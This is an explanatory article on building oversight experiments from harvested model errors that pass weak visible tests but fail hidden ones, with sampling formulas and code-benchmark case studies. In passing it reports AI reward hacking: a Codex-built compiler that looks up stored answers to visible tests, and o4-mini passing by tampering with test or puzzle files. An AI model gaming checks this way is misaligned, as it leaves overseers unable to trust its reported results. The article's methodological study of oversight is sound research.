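# Harvesting naturally occurring wrong model outputs that pass weak checks

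## Why oversight experiments need wrong answers, and where they come from

Language models write more programs, proofs and reports than people can read closely, and other models increasingly check them. An oversight experiment tests how well such checking works. The experimenter gathers outputs already known to be right or wrong, gives them to a checker without saying which is which, and compares the checker's verdicts with the truth. The checker being tested is called the *overseer* and may be a person, a model or a team. The model that wrote the outputs is the *generator*.

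Oversight experiments need wrong outputs, and getting suitable ones is a good part of the work. The experimenter can have someone deliberately put a mistake into sound work, which makes a *planted error*. Or the experimenter can sample many outputs from a generator and keep those that pass a quick, incomplete test but fail a more thorough one. Each of these is a *harvested error*, which a model produced while attempting the task, without being asked to make a mistake.

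### What the experiment measures

Oversight matters most on tasks where the overseer cannot simply work out the answer, but the experimenter may not know the answer to such tasks either. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way around this problem, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier and called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants work with the model and may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they mark the result. The participants are therefore in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that the experts in the experiment still know the answers.

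In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues dropped the experts too, and used exam and reading questions that already had an answer key. People who could chat with an unreliable model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. Without experts, nobody can measure the best performance the model could have reached, but the experiment becomes cheap enough to repeat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, went further and replaced the human participants with weaker language models.

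Experiments keep the overseer from the truth in different ways. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human judges three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. Kenton and colleagues withheld the source article from the judge on some tasks. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked models to review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each reviewer saw a specification and one module, without file names or comments that might give the answer away. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) showed the overseer the specification, the program and some of the tests, but not the tests used to decide whether the program was right.

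The *miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because an overseer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the faulty modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

Combining both numbers into one accuracy figure makes the problem worse. Dong's generator produced 910 programs that passed every test and 110 that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. An overseer that approved all 1,020 without reading them would be right 89% of the time. Only the wrong outputs can expose such an overseer, and an experiment needs enough of them, because with only ten, one changed verdict moves the miss rate by ten percentage points.

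The literature has no settled vocabulary for these rates. Mahmud's "false acceptance" and "false rejection" correspond to misses and false alarms. Dong reports recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and uses "false positive" for a flag on a correct program, which is a false alarm. Wen and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong output that a person approves, which is a miss, so the two papers' false positive rates measure opposite errors.

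### Tasks that come with their own wrong answers

Much early work on oversight avoided the supply problem by using multiple-choice questions. The reading questions in the trial by Bowman and colleagues come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test comprehension of long texts. Hired writers read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and wrote ten questions on it, each with four answer options. Other people then read the whole passage without a time limit, chose an answer to each question, said whether it had a single best answer, and named the most tempting of the other options. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority agreed on the answer and a majority found the question clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 met both conditions.

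Each question in such a dataset comes with three wrong answers that several careful readers have rejected. The experimenter only has to pick one, either at random, as Kenton and colleagues did, or by taking the most tempting, as Wen and colleagues did. A model can then write an argument for the wrong answer. In the set-up that Kenton and colleagues call consultancy, a model must do this half the time. The experimenter sets the proportion of wrong answers and always knows which ones are wrong.

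Pang and colleagues chose this format because free-text answers are difficult to score fairly, and automatic measures that compare a text with a reference may not capture how good it is. The same problem makes open-ended tasks harder to use, but much of the work that people want checked is open-ended. A model asked for a program returns one program, without a wrong alternative or an answer key. The program may well be correct. If it is wrong, somebody has to discover that before it can be used in an experiment, and there would be little need for an overseer if errors were easy to find.

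Ready-made wrong answers have a further limitation. A wrong option in a reading test is a mistake that a question writer thought would be tempting, and it is only about eleven tokens long. How an overseer handles it may tell us little about how the same overseer would handle forty lines of code with one bad assumption. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), from OpenAI, calls the multiple-choice setting a toy one that was invaluable early on, and argues that oversight methods must now be shown to work on realistic tasks.

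### Planting errors

McAleese and colleagues planted most of their errors. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had caught it in review, and checked that a model trained to criticise code missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other experimenters plant errors by applying a rule. To make wrong proofs for a set of logic puzzles, Kenton and colleagues took the correct chain of reasoning and negated its statements, changing "is" to "is not" and "is not" to "is".

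The main advantage of planting errors is that the experimenter knows what each error is and where it is. This matters when the overseer has to explain a verdict, because an overseer can reject a faulty program while complaining about a line that is fine. If the bug is on record, a rater only has to check whether the complaint matches it. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another more often when they had such a record than when they judged criticisms of ordinary model output. Planting also provides a dependable supply of errors, since many ordinary answers contain no serious fault but a contractor can damage as many as the budget allows.

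Errors inserted by people or programs may differ from the ones models make. Inserted bugs may also leave traces of the editing, so McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to guess whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models struggled to do this, so the traces cannot have been obvious. They still list as a limitation that inserted bugs differ considerably from the errors models make unprompted. Mahmud compared inserted and real errors on the same circuit designs and found that reviewing models missed the real ones more often.

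### Harvesting errors

Harvesting starts from real model mistakes and uses two tests. The *weak check* is a quick, incomplete test that an output must pass to enter the set, such as a few visible unit tests (short pieces of code that run a program on a given input and compare the result with the expected one) or a plausibility score. The *stronger check*, which the overseer does not see, is a more complete test used to label each output right or wrong, such as a hidden set of unit tests or a reference answer.

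| | Passes the stronger check | Fails the stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the weak check** | Correct output: kept, to measure false alarms | **Harvested error: kept, to measure misses** |
| **Fails the weak check** | Discarded: the two checks disagree | Discarded: an error that the weak check caught |

The overseer sees the top row. For code, the lower left cell is often nearly empty because a program that fails a simple test seldom passes a thorough one. A plausibility score, however, can easily reject a correct answer that looks odd. Dong's study follows this table closely. A model from the Claude Haiku family attempted each of 540 short Python problems twice, producing 1,080 programs. Of these, 910 passed both sets of tests, 110 passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and Dong discarded the 60 that failed the visible tests.

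In practice, somebody runs the weak check before an overseer reviews an output. A program that fails its visible tests, for example, goes back to its author without review. An overseer adds the ability to catch errors that the check misses, so experiments should test overseers on those errors and discard wrong outputs that fail the check, even when wrong outputs are scarce.

Sometimes the weak check requires only that a program run and return something. For a set of school arithmetic problems, Kenton and colleagues had a model write 32 short programs per problem, ran them, and kept one whose result matched the reference answer and one whose result did not.

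Harvesting supplies wrong answers less dependably than planting does, and either errors or passing solutions can be scarce. About a tenth of Dong's programs were harvested errors, and Dong ran a second round because the first produced too few. McAleese and colleagues had the opposite difficulty in a side experiment on competition programming, where the problems were so hard that they had to sample heavily to find solutions that passed.

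A harvested error is a real model mistake that got past a check, so not every real mistake qualifies. McAleese and colleagues also tested on natural bugs, taken from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had scored low and in which the rater had pointed out a clear fault. No one inserted these bugs, but each was in the set because a person had noticed it, and they remark that such bugs are typically easier for people to spot.

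### One function, two errors

Suppose that the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, averaging the two middle values when the list has an even length. A generator answers:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the element at position `len(xs)//2`, where `//` divides and rounds down and Python counts positions from zero. It passes the weak check because the visible tests happen to use lists of odd length. For `[3, 1, 2]`, the sorted list is `[1, 2, 3]`, and the function correctly returns the element at position 1, which is 2. For `[7]`, it correctly returns 7. The hidden tests include `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, whose median is 2.5, but the function returns the element at position 2, which is 3. The program therefore fails the stronger check and is added to the set as a harvested error.

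To plant an error in the same function, the experimenter starts from a correct version and changes one character:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s)//2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m-1] + s[m]) // 2    # correct version: / 2
```

The comment in this program is for the reader, and the overseer would not see it. The program passes the same visible tests and fails the same hidden one, returning 2 where the answer is 2.5. Both programs would fall in the same cell of the table above, but a reviewer would have to find their errors differently. The planted error is in a line that handles even-length lists, and a reviewer who reads that line closely may notice the wrong kind of division. The harvested program has no such line. All of its code is valid and does something sensible, but it never treats even-length lists separately, so the reviewer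 has to think of that case unprompted to find the error.

The example also shows a drawback of harvesting. The hidden test establishes that the first program is wrong and gives an input on which it fails, but it doesn't show where the error is or explain it. Anyone can work out both for a two-line function, but for a long program or a proof this may take somebody hours, and the alternative is to score only the verdict.

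A larger restriction is that harvesting yields only errors that some check can confirm. Such checks exist for small programs, which can be run against hidden tests, and for school mathematics, which has reference answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses a different kind of work, such as judging how relevant an experiment is to deciding whether an AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly working towards its own aims. No test suite can grade that judgement. A model's bad answer may be exactly the kind of mistake that an overseer ought to catch, but without a stronger check nobody can label it wrong, so it never enters a harvested set. Errors can still be planted in such work, at least where an expert can damage a good argument in a way that other experts would recognise.

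The weak check also removes some wrong programs from the set. If the generator had forgotten to sort the list, the program would have returned 1 instead of 2 on the visible test `[3, 1, 2]` and been discarded. An overseer tested on harvested errors therefore never sees that mistake. Dong describes the wrong programs in the study as "the residue that already survived the visible tests", and adds that this is by construction the harder part. These programs are certainly harder for the visible tests to catch. Whether they are also harder for an overseer, who may read the code without running it, depends on how the errors the weak check missed differ from those it caught.

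## How a set of harvested errors is built, step by step

To harvest errors, an experimenter runs a generator on a collection of problems and discards most of its outputs.

1. Choose problems that have a trustworthy stronger check.
2. Sample N outputs per problem from each generator, at a temperature above zero.
3. Run the weak check on every output and drop those that fail.
4. Run the stronger check on the survivors and label each one right or wrong.
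5. Remove near-duplicates.
6. Cap the number of items that any one problem can contribute.
7. Add correct outputs that passed the same weak check, from the same generators and, where possible, the same problems.
8. Remove the labels and anything else that gives the answer away, and shuffle the items.
9. Log everything discarded at each step, with the reason.

Few published datasets include every step. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) all tested models as judges of model-written answers, and they document most of the steps in detail. Their wrong answers are real model mistakes, but none of the papers describes a separate weak check, so a simple test would probably have caught some of the mistakes.

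### Problems, generators and tests

The stronger check decides every label, and one bad test can mislabel many outputs, so whether a problem is usable depends largely on the quality of its checks. Newer problems are also more useful, because a generator that saw a problem and its solution in training will rarely get it wrong, and an overseer that saw them can judge from memory. Jiang and colleagues used 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench that first appeared between May 2023 and April 2025. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems so that models can be tested on ones they didn't see in training.

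Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a hundred samples would be nearly identical. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from each of 15 models, with a default temperature of 0.7. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 per problem to measure how many problems a model can solve with repeated attempts. An experimenter who needs more errors could raise the temperature, but the model might then make mistakes that its ordinary users never see. Drawing more samples at the usual temperature avoids this but takes more compute.

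A weak generator also produces more errors, but they are the wrong kind if the overseer will later supervise a strong generator. Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject wrong answers much less often when a stronger model wrote them.

Tan and colleagues decided against using several generators at once because models differ in style, which a judge can use as a shortcut, and because judges tend to favour their own writing. They took all their answers from GPT-4o, and later built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether a single source biases the result. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers but only 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own answers and 53.9% on Claude's. A model overseer should therefore face errors from at least one generator other than itself. The experimenter should also report results for each generator separately, because they can differ widely.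 Twelve judges tested by Jiang and colleagues averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, although part of that gap may arise because the two models fail on different problems.

For code, the experimenter must also decide which tests are visible. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made up to three tests per problem visible and hid the rest. With fewer visible tests, more wrong programs pass, including crude ones that no working team would send to a reviewer. For example, a program that fails a fifth of all tests passes three randomly chosen ones about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but passes ten only about one time in nine. The sensible choice is to make visible only the tests that would really run before review, such as the examples in the problem statement.

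### How many samples it takes

Suppose that each sample for a given problem has probability p of passing the weak check and failing the stronger one. The chance that a sample is not a harvested error is then 1 − p. If the samples are independent, the chance that none of the N samples is one is (1 − p)^N, and at least one harvested error turns up with probability

**1 − (1 − p)^N**

With N = 100, this is about 87% for p = 0.02 and 18% for p = 0.002. To reach 90%, the experimenter needs 114 samples at p = 0.02 and 1,151 at p = 0.002.

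Real values of p vary widely. Dong's short Python problems gave an average of about 0.10. Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini solve arithmetic puzzles by filling in a Python file. A second file tested the answer, and the model could edit both. Of roughly 16,000 attempts, 15,599 passed the test file, and about 1.2% of those were wrong when checked against the original puzzle, so p was about 0.012. In those cases the model had passed by tampering with the test or the puzzle, not by making an honest mistake.

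Because p differs from problem to problem, the formula should be applied to each problem with its own p and the results averaged. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does the equivalent calculation for correct solutions. Suppose that half the problems have p = 0.04 and the other half p = 0, so the average is 0.02. With a hundred samples per problem, putting the average into the formula gives a harvested error for 87% of problems, but the correct figure is 49%. For a given average p, uneven values always lower the yield.

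*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that for any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, that chance falls much more slowly, because some problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Harvesting errors should follow the same pattern. Early samples would collect errors from problems the generator often gets wrong, and each later batch would add errors from fewer new problems.

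A pilot run helps to choose how many samples to draw per problem. If a problem gave C harvested errors in N pilot samples, a random k of those samples include at least one with probability 1 − (N−C choose k)/(N choose k). One harvested error in 20 samples means a 25% chance of finding one in five. Brown and colleagues use the same estimate for correct solutions. The formula uses only the pilot's results, though, so it can miss rare errors. If each sample has probability p = 0.002 of being a harvested error, 20 samples will contain none 96% of the time, the same result as when p = 0.

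### Which problems are left

For each problem, p is the chance that the generator gets it wrong multiplied by the *pass probability*, the chance that a wrong output passes the weak check. If either is zero, more sampling will not yield any errors for the set. The set is therefore biased before any overseer sees it. An invented harvest with 100 samples for each of five problems illustrates this bias.

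| Problem | Correct | Harvested errors | Fail the weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solved | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B: usually solved | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| C: contains a common trap | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| D: never solved | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| E: always visibly wrong | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Problems A and E contribute no errors. Of the 115 harvested errors, 70 come from C, so the miss rate on the raw set would mostly reflect how the overseer handles one trap. A cap of four errors per problem gives B, C and D equal weight. If the experimenter also requires a correct output for each problem, D drops out and only two of the five problems remain. Losing D is a drawback, because people arguably need an overseer most on problems that the generator never solves.

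Published sets shrink by about as much. Tan and colleagues sampled answers to 1,400 exam questions and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, which left 347 for GPT-4o and 233 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose this rule because they expected a model that answers a question inconsistently to also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues applied the same rule to their 1,055 problems and were left with 200 to 430, depending on the generator.

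The surviving problems are also unevenly spread in difficulty. With five attempts per problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both right and wrong programs for 256 problems, and for 158 of those it was right four times out of five. Most of the problems in this generator's set are therefore ones it usually solves, so the set provides little evidence about its errors on problems it can't solve.

### Duplicates, caps and the log

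The 70 errors from problem C may contain only a handful of distinct mistakes. In the median example above, another sample might make the same mistake with different code, storing the sorted list in a variable before picking the same element. Comparing what wrong programs return on the hidden tests works better than comparing their text, because two programs that return the same wrong values on every input very likely share a mistake. Correct programs all return the same values, so the experimenter has to compare their code, for example after giving the variables standard names.

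Multiple outputs for one problem make a result look more certain than it is, even when they aren't near-duplicates. If the overseer's verdicts on outputs for the same problem have a correlation of ρ, then m such outputs carry about as much information as m/(1 + (m−1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, seventy outputs are worth about 2.0 independent ones and four are worth 1.6, so a reviewer's time is better spent on new problems than on the other 66 outputs. Tan and colleagues allow one right and one wrong answer per question. Zhou and colleagues allow eight answers per problem and generator, four right and four wrong where possible.

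A cap changes the meaning of the miss rate, however. Suppose an overseer misses 20% of the errors on problem B, 80% on C and 50% on D. The capped set gives a miss rate of 50%. Weighting each problem by the number of errors the generator made on it gives 67%, which is a better estimate of the share of this generator's errors on these problems that the overseer would miss. Both figures are legitimate, but computing the weighted one requires a record of how many errors the cap removed.

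Mahmud kept such a log. Most of the faulty circuit designs came from a list of 274 recorded failures by code-writing models. Mahmud dropped eight because the specification or a comment gave the answer away, 15 because one of the two modules did not compile or the reference failed its own test, and 148 because the set keeps only one failure per design. Six more turned out on inspection not to be real faults, which left 97. Without the log, a reader could not tell that the limit of one per design removed far more failures than all the quality checks together.

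### Correct outputs from the same source

If a model wrote the wrong programs and a textbook supplied the right ones, an overseer could tell them apart by style without checking whether they are correct. Taking both from the same generator mostly prevents this. The right and wrong answers in *JudgeBench* average 562 and 561 tokens, so an overseer can't use length to tell them apart. Mahmud's correct modules are reference designs rather than model outputs, so they may differ in style from the wrong ones.

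The correct outputs must pass the same weak check. If the check were a plausibility score and only the wrong outputs had to pass it, the set would mix polished wrong answers with some odd-looking correct ones. An overseer that flags odd-looking answers would then raise false alarms on correct outputs that the score would normally have removed before review.

The correct outputs should also come from the same problems as the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept correct answers more readily on easy problems, while difficulty has no consistent effect on how often they catch wrong ones. Drawing correct outputs mainly from easy problems would therefore make the false alarm rate look too low. Zhou and colleagues' sampling rule has a little of this weakness. When a problem has fewer than four answers of one kind, they make up the number with the other kind, so the hardest problems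 supply mostly wrong answers and the easiest supply mostly correct ones. One way to keep problems like D is to count them towards the miss rate and report results for the matched problems separately.

A response can reveal its label even after the label column is deleted. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a test in which models judged the reasoning behind answers to multiple-choice questions. The experimenters deleted the final answer letter from each response but acknowledge that the remaining text may still make the answer obvious, for instance where the generator had already stated it.

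### The share of wrong outputs

Tan et al. and Jiang et al. show the judge a right and a wrong answer side by side and ask which is better. This setup reveals that one answer is wrong, which an overseer would not be told in ordinary use. It also yields a single accuracy figure instead of separate miss and false alarm rates. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy on code by up to 14%. For most oversight experiments it is better to show outputs one at a time, and the experimenter must then decide how many should be wrong.

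For a given number of items, an even split of correct and wrong outputs measures both rates about equally well, but most reviewers see a very different mix. If half of the outputs are wrong, an overseer that misses 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones is right in nine out of ten rejections. If only 100 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the same overseer rejects 90 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. This calculation can be redone for any other mix from the two rates, but not from a single accuracy figure. Separate rates also distinguish the effects of problem difficulty and generator strength that Zhou and colleagues found.

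The sum assumes that the two rates stay the same when the mix changes, and for people they may not. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a luggage scan. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. In earlier experiments that they cite, miss rates rose from 10% to 30% or 40% just because targets were rarer. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the average may be inflated, but the direction is consistent. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same pattern among readers of breast scans, who missed cancers when 1% of cases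 had one and found the same cancers when half did.

People who review a set that is half wrong may catch errors that they would miss at work, although code review may not work exactly like a search for tumours. A model that judges each output in a fresh conversation can't learn from earlier items how common errors are, but the wording of its prompt can still make them seem common or rare. For human overseers, the remedy is a second run in which errors are as rare as in practice. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, so the run should give such feedback only if the real job does. If one output in twenty is wrong, the participants have to review 2,000 outputs to meet 100 harvested errors.

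## Code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones

Code is the standard material for harvesting errors because the weak check and the stronger check can both be test suites. The experimenter decides which tests are visible and which are hidden, and can make either check stricter by adding tests. Running a program also takes few resources, and the result doesn't depend on a reader's judgement.

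*OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran models' programs against increasing numbers of the official tests for 232 contest problems. Every model's measured score fell as the number of tests rose. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test applied. The fall therefore comes from programs that passed the smaller set of tests and failed the larger one, which are the programs an experimenter harvests.

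### Which errors survive a few tests

A program that crashes on every input, or prints "Answer: 3" where the test expects "3", fails the first test, but one that is wrong on only 1% of inputs passes ten randomly chosen tests 90% of the time and 200 tests 13% of the time.

Real tests are not random, however. One test with an empty list may catch a mistake that a thousand tests with ordinary lists would miss. Four kinds of error often get past a few visible tests because the examples in a problem statement tend to be short, tidy and typical.

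| Kind of error | Example | Why visible tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary case | The median function above, which is wrong for lists of even length | All the visible lists have odd length |
| Misread specification | The program returns any route, but the task asks for the shortest | Each example has only one route |
| Slow algorithm | The program tries every combination | The example inputs are tiny |
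| Rare input format | The program assumes that every date includes a year | All the example dates do |

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) prints in full a contest problem that shows how a slow program can pass the visible tests. The task is to decide whether someone typing one string could produce another by pressing Backspace instead of some of the letters. The longest example string has six letters, so a program that tries every choice of keystrokes tries at most 64. But the problem allows strings of 100,000 letters, on which the same program would never finish.

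Hidden tests have to target such errors deliberately. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write programs that generate three types of test input. The first type covers all small inputs, to catch boundary cases. The second consists of large random and extreme inputs, which expose overflow, rounding errors and plausible shortcuts. The third is designed to make slow algorithms take as long as possible. On 720 recent problems, the full suite accepted 1.3% of wrong model-written programs. Leaving out any one type raised this only to between 1.4% and 1.7%, with a margin of about 0.2 points on each figure. Many wrong programs evidently fail more than one type of test.

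A real example comes from Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates:

```python
for c in coords:
    if im(c):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

A user reported that this error also appeared for ordinary coordinates when SymPy's automatic evaluation was off. The cause was the function `im`, which normally gives the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it always returned something that Python treats as true. A coding agent called CodeStory fixed the complaint by running the check only when evaluation is on:

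```python
if evaluate:
    for c in coords:
        if im(c):
            raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

The unwanted error disappears and the tests pass. But with evaluation off, SymPy now also accepts a point whose first coordinate is the square root of −1. The developers fixed the error by changing the condition to `im(c).is_zero is False`, which still rejects such points. A reviewer can see from CodeStory's patch that it sometimes skips the check, but Wang, Pradel and Liu had to read the definitions of `im` and `is_zero` elsewhere in the library to establish that this is a mistake.

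Research on automated program repair, in which software writes fixes for bugs, distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones. A plausible patch passes the tests used to validate it, while a correct one also does what the developers intended. When the weak check is a test suite, a harvested error is therefore a plausible but incorrect program. TrickyBugs is a ready-made collection of such programs.

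### How many wrong programs get through

DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for a contest problem and kept those that passed the example tests. This weak check removed about 99% of the programs but could still leave tens of thousands for a single problem.

Li and colleagues checked how often a program that passed all their tests was still wrong. They chose 50 problems that one of their smaller models appeared to have solved, and read one passing program for each. With the tests they had collected, about 12 per problem, 31 of the 50 programs (62%) were wrong. One reason was that the contest site Codeforces did not display tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the collected tests lacked the long ones, which are the most likely to expose a slow program.

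To generate more tests, Li and colleagues made small random changes to existing inputs, such as adding one to a number or swapping two characters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer. The average number of tests per problem rose to about 204, and the share of wrong programs in a new sample of 50 fell to 4%.

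That 4% is two programs out of 50, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The drop from 62% is far too large to be chance, but it reflects both the extra tests and the removal of poorly tested problems. Each problem contributed one program, however many had passed, so the figures describe the problems that the model seemed to solve and don't measure the share of all wrong programs that pass.

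The same check found errors in 30% of passing programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with about eight tests each. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that EvalPlus later enlarged HumanEval's test suites by recombining existing test inputs. The paper adds that this method works less well for contest problems, whose inputs must often obey complicated rules that a random change can break.

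Slow programs remained common even with AlphaCode's larger test suites, where 46% of the passing programs were either wrong or too slow. An experimenter must therefore decide in advance whether a slow program counts as wrong. If it does, the stronger check needs large inputs and a strict time limit. If it doesn't, the overseer's instructions should say that speed doesn't matter, or the experiment will count valid complaints about speed as false alarms.

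### Two different rates

Newer studies usually report the pass probability, which is the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts. AlphaCode's rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Both often go by the name "false positive rate", but they can differ enormously. If a share w of all programs is wrong, and a suite accepts every correct program and a share a of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

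**wa / (wa + 1 − w)**

Suppose 8% of wrong programs pass the visible tests (a = 0.08) and all correct programs do. If half of a generator's programs are wrong, only 7% of those that pass are wrong. If 99% are wrong, as may happen on very hard problems, the figure is 89%. The same test suite can therefore look strict or useless depending on how often the generator fails.

*AutoCode* measures how often wrong programs pass published test suites, using 195,988 programs written by people for 7,538 problems. Half of the programs were wrong according to the contest's official judge. AlphaCode's dataset, CodeContests, accepted 7.7% of the wrong programs. Three newer datasets accepted more, with CodeContests+ at 8.6%, TACO at 11.5% and HardTests at 12.1%. AutoCode's own suites accepted 3.7%.

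The slightly worse result for CodeContests+ is surprising, because Wang, Liu and colleagues built it to improve on CodeContests. A language model wrote a program to generate inputs for each problem, and a second program checked that every input obeyed the problem's rules. The team tested both datasets on 1.72 million programs already known to be right or wrong. With an average of 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ reliably separated right programs from wrong ones on over 80% more problems than CodeContests did with about 100 tests.

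Most of this gain came from accepting correct programs. About a third of the generated tests in CodeContests broke their problem's rules, and a test with an invalid input can reject correct programs as well as wrong ones. A low pass probability doesn't make a suite suitable as the stronger check, because a suite that rejected every program would have a pass probability of zero. The number of tests isn't a reliable guide either. The suites in *OJBench* average 32 tests per problem, but they come from the contest organisers, and *OJBench* confirmed that contestants' correct programs pass them.

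### When the tests cover features one at a time

Short contest problems may eventually become too easy to supply many errors, so a natural next step is to ask for larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). An agent receives a written specification and a visible test suite, and revises its program until the tests pass or its budget runs out. A hidden suite then tests the result.

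The two suites differ by design. Each visible test exercises one feature, and each hidden test combines several. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification already calls for such combinations, so the hidden tests add no new requirements. On average a task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests, and a reference program passes them all. The score is the gap

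**Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed**

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with three agent programs (Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode), several models and three ways of choosing which draft to revise next. Visible scores were close to 100% for almost every combination, so they barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Hidden scores differed widely. Models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, but none had a gap of zero. Claude Code still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

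Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, because some short tasks involve difficult interactions and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

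The gaps in the following cases arose in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a separate project, under human supervision. Zhao and colleagues tested the finished program without asking any agent to revise it.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | Each feature works alone, but features cannot share information |
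| C compiler by Codex | 97% | 0% | It looks up stored answers to the visible tests |
| Earlier draft of that compiler | 53% | 43% | It is a real compiler, but an incomplete one |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | It accepts invalid programs |

The database is the clearest case of a harvested error. Its code for grouping rows cannot find columns from a joined table, so a query that joins and then groups fails. An overseer could read the code for each feature and see nothing wrong, because the mistake is in how the features connect.

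Codex's compiler looks up stored answers instead of compiling. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for each visible test and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The draft-selection procedure chose this version over the genuine compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap "reward hacking", but they found that deliberate tricks like this one were rare and that most failures resembled the database. Experimenters should separate these two kinds of failure, because recognising a table of stored answers doesn't show that an overseer can find honest mistakes.

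Claude's C Compiler had passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs before this test. All of those programs were valid C, so the suite never checked whether the compiler rejects invalid ones. The compiler accepted, for example, a program that declares the same variable twice and one that calls a function with too many arguments. Even a large weak check can miss a whole class of errors if none of its tests covers that class.

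Adding more visible tests did not reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks. Apparently, the agents could fix some combinations once a test revealed the problem, but others were too hard for them.

### What stronger models do to the supply

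If stronger models have smaller gaps, an experimenter who keeps the same tasks should expect to harvest fewer errors as generators improve. The decline may be slower than the gap suggests, because the gap is an average over tests, while a program can be harvested if it fails even one hidden test. If a program had a 2% chance of failing each of 93 hidden tests, and the failures were independent, it would pass all 93 only 15% of the time (0.98^93 ≈ 0.15). A model with an average gap of two points could therefore produce a harvested error in 85% of its attempts. The true figure would be lower, since one mistake often causes several failures, but a small gap doesn't imply that wrong programs are rare.

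The experimenter must also decide how strict the weak check is. If a program has to pass every visible test, only the database above enters the set. A threshold of 95% would also admit the table of stored answers and Claude's C Compiler.

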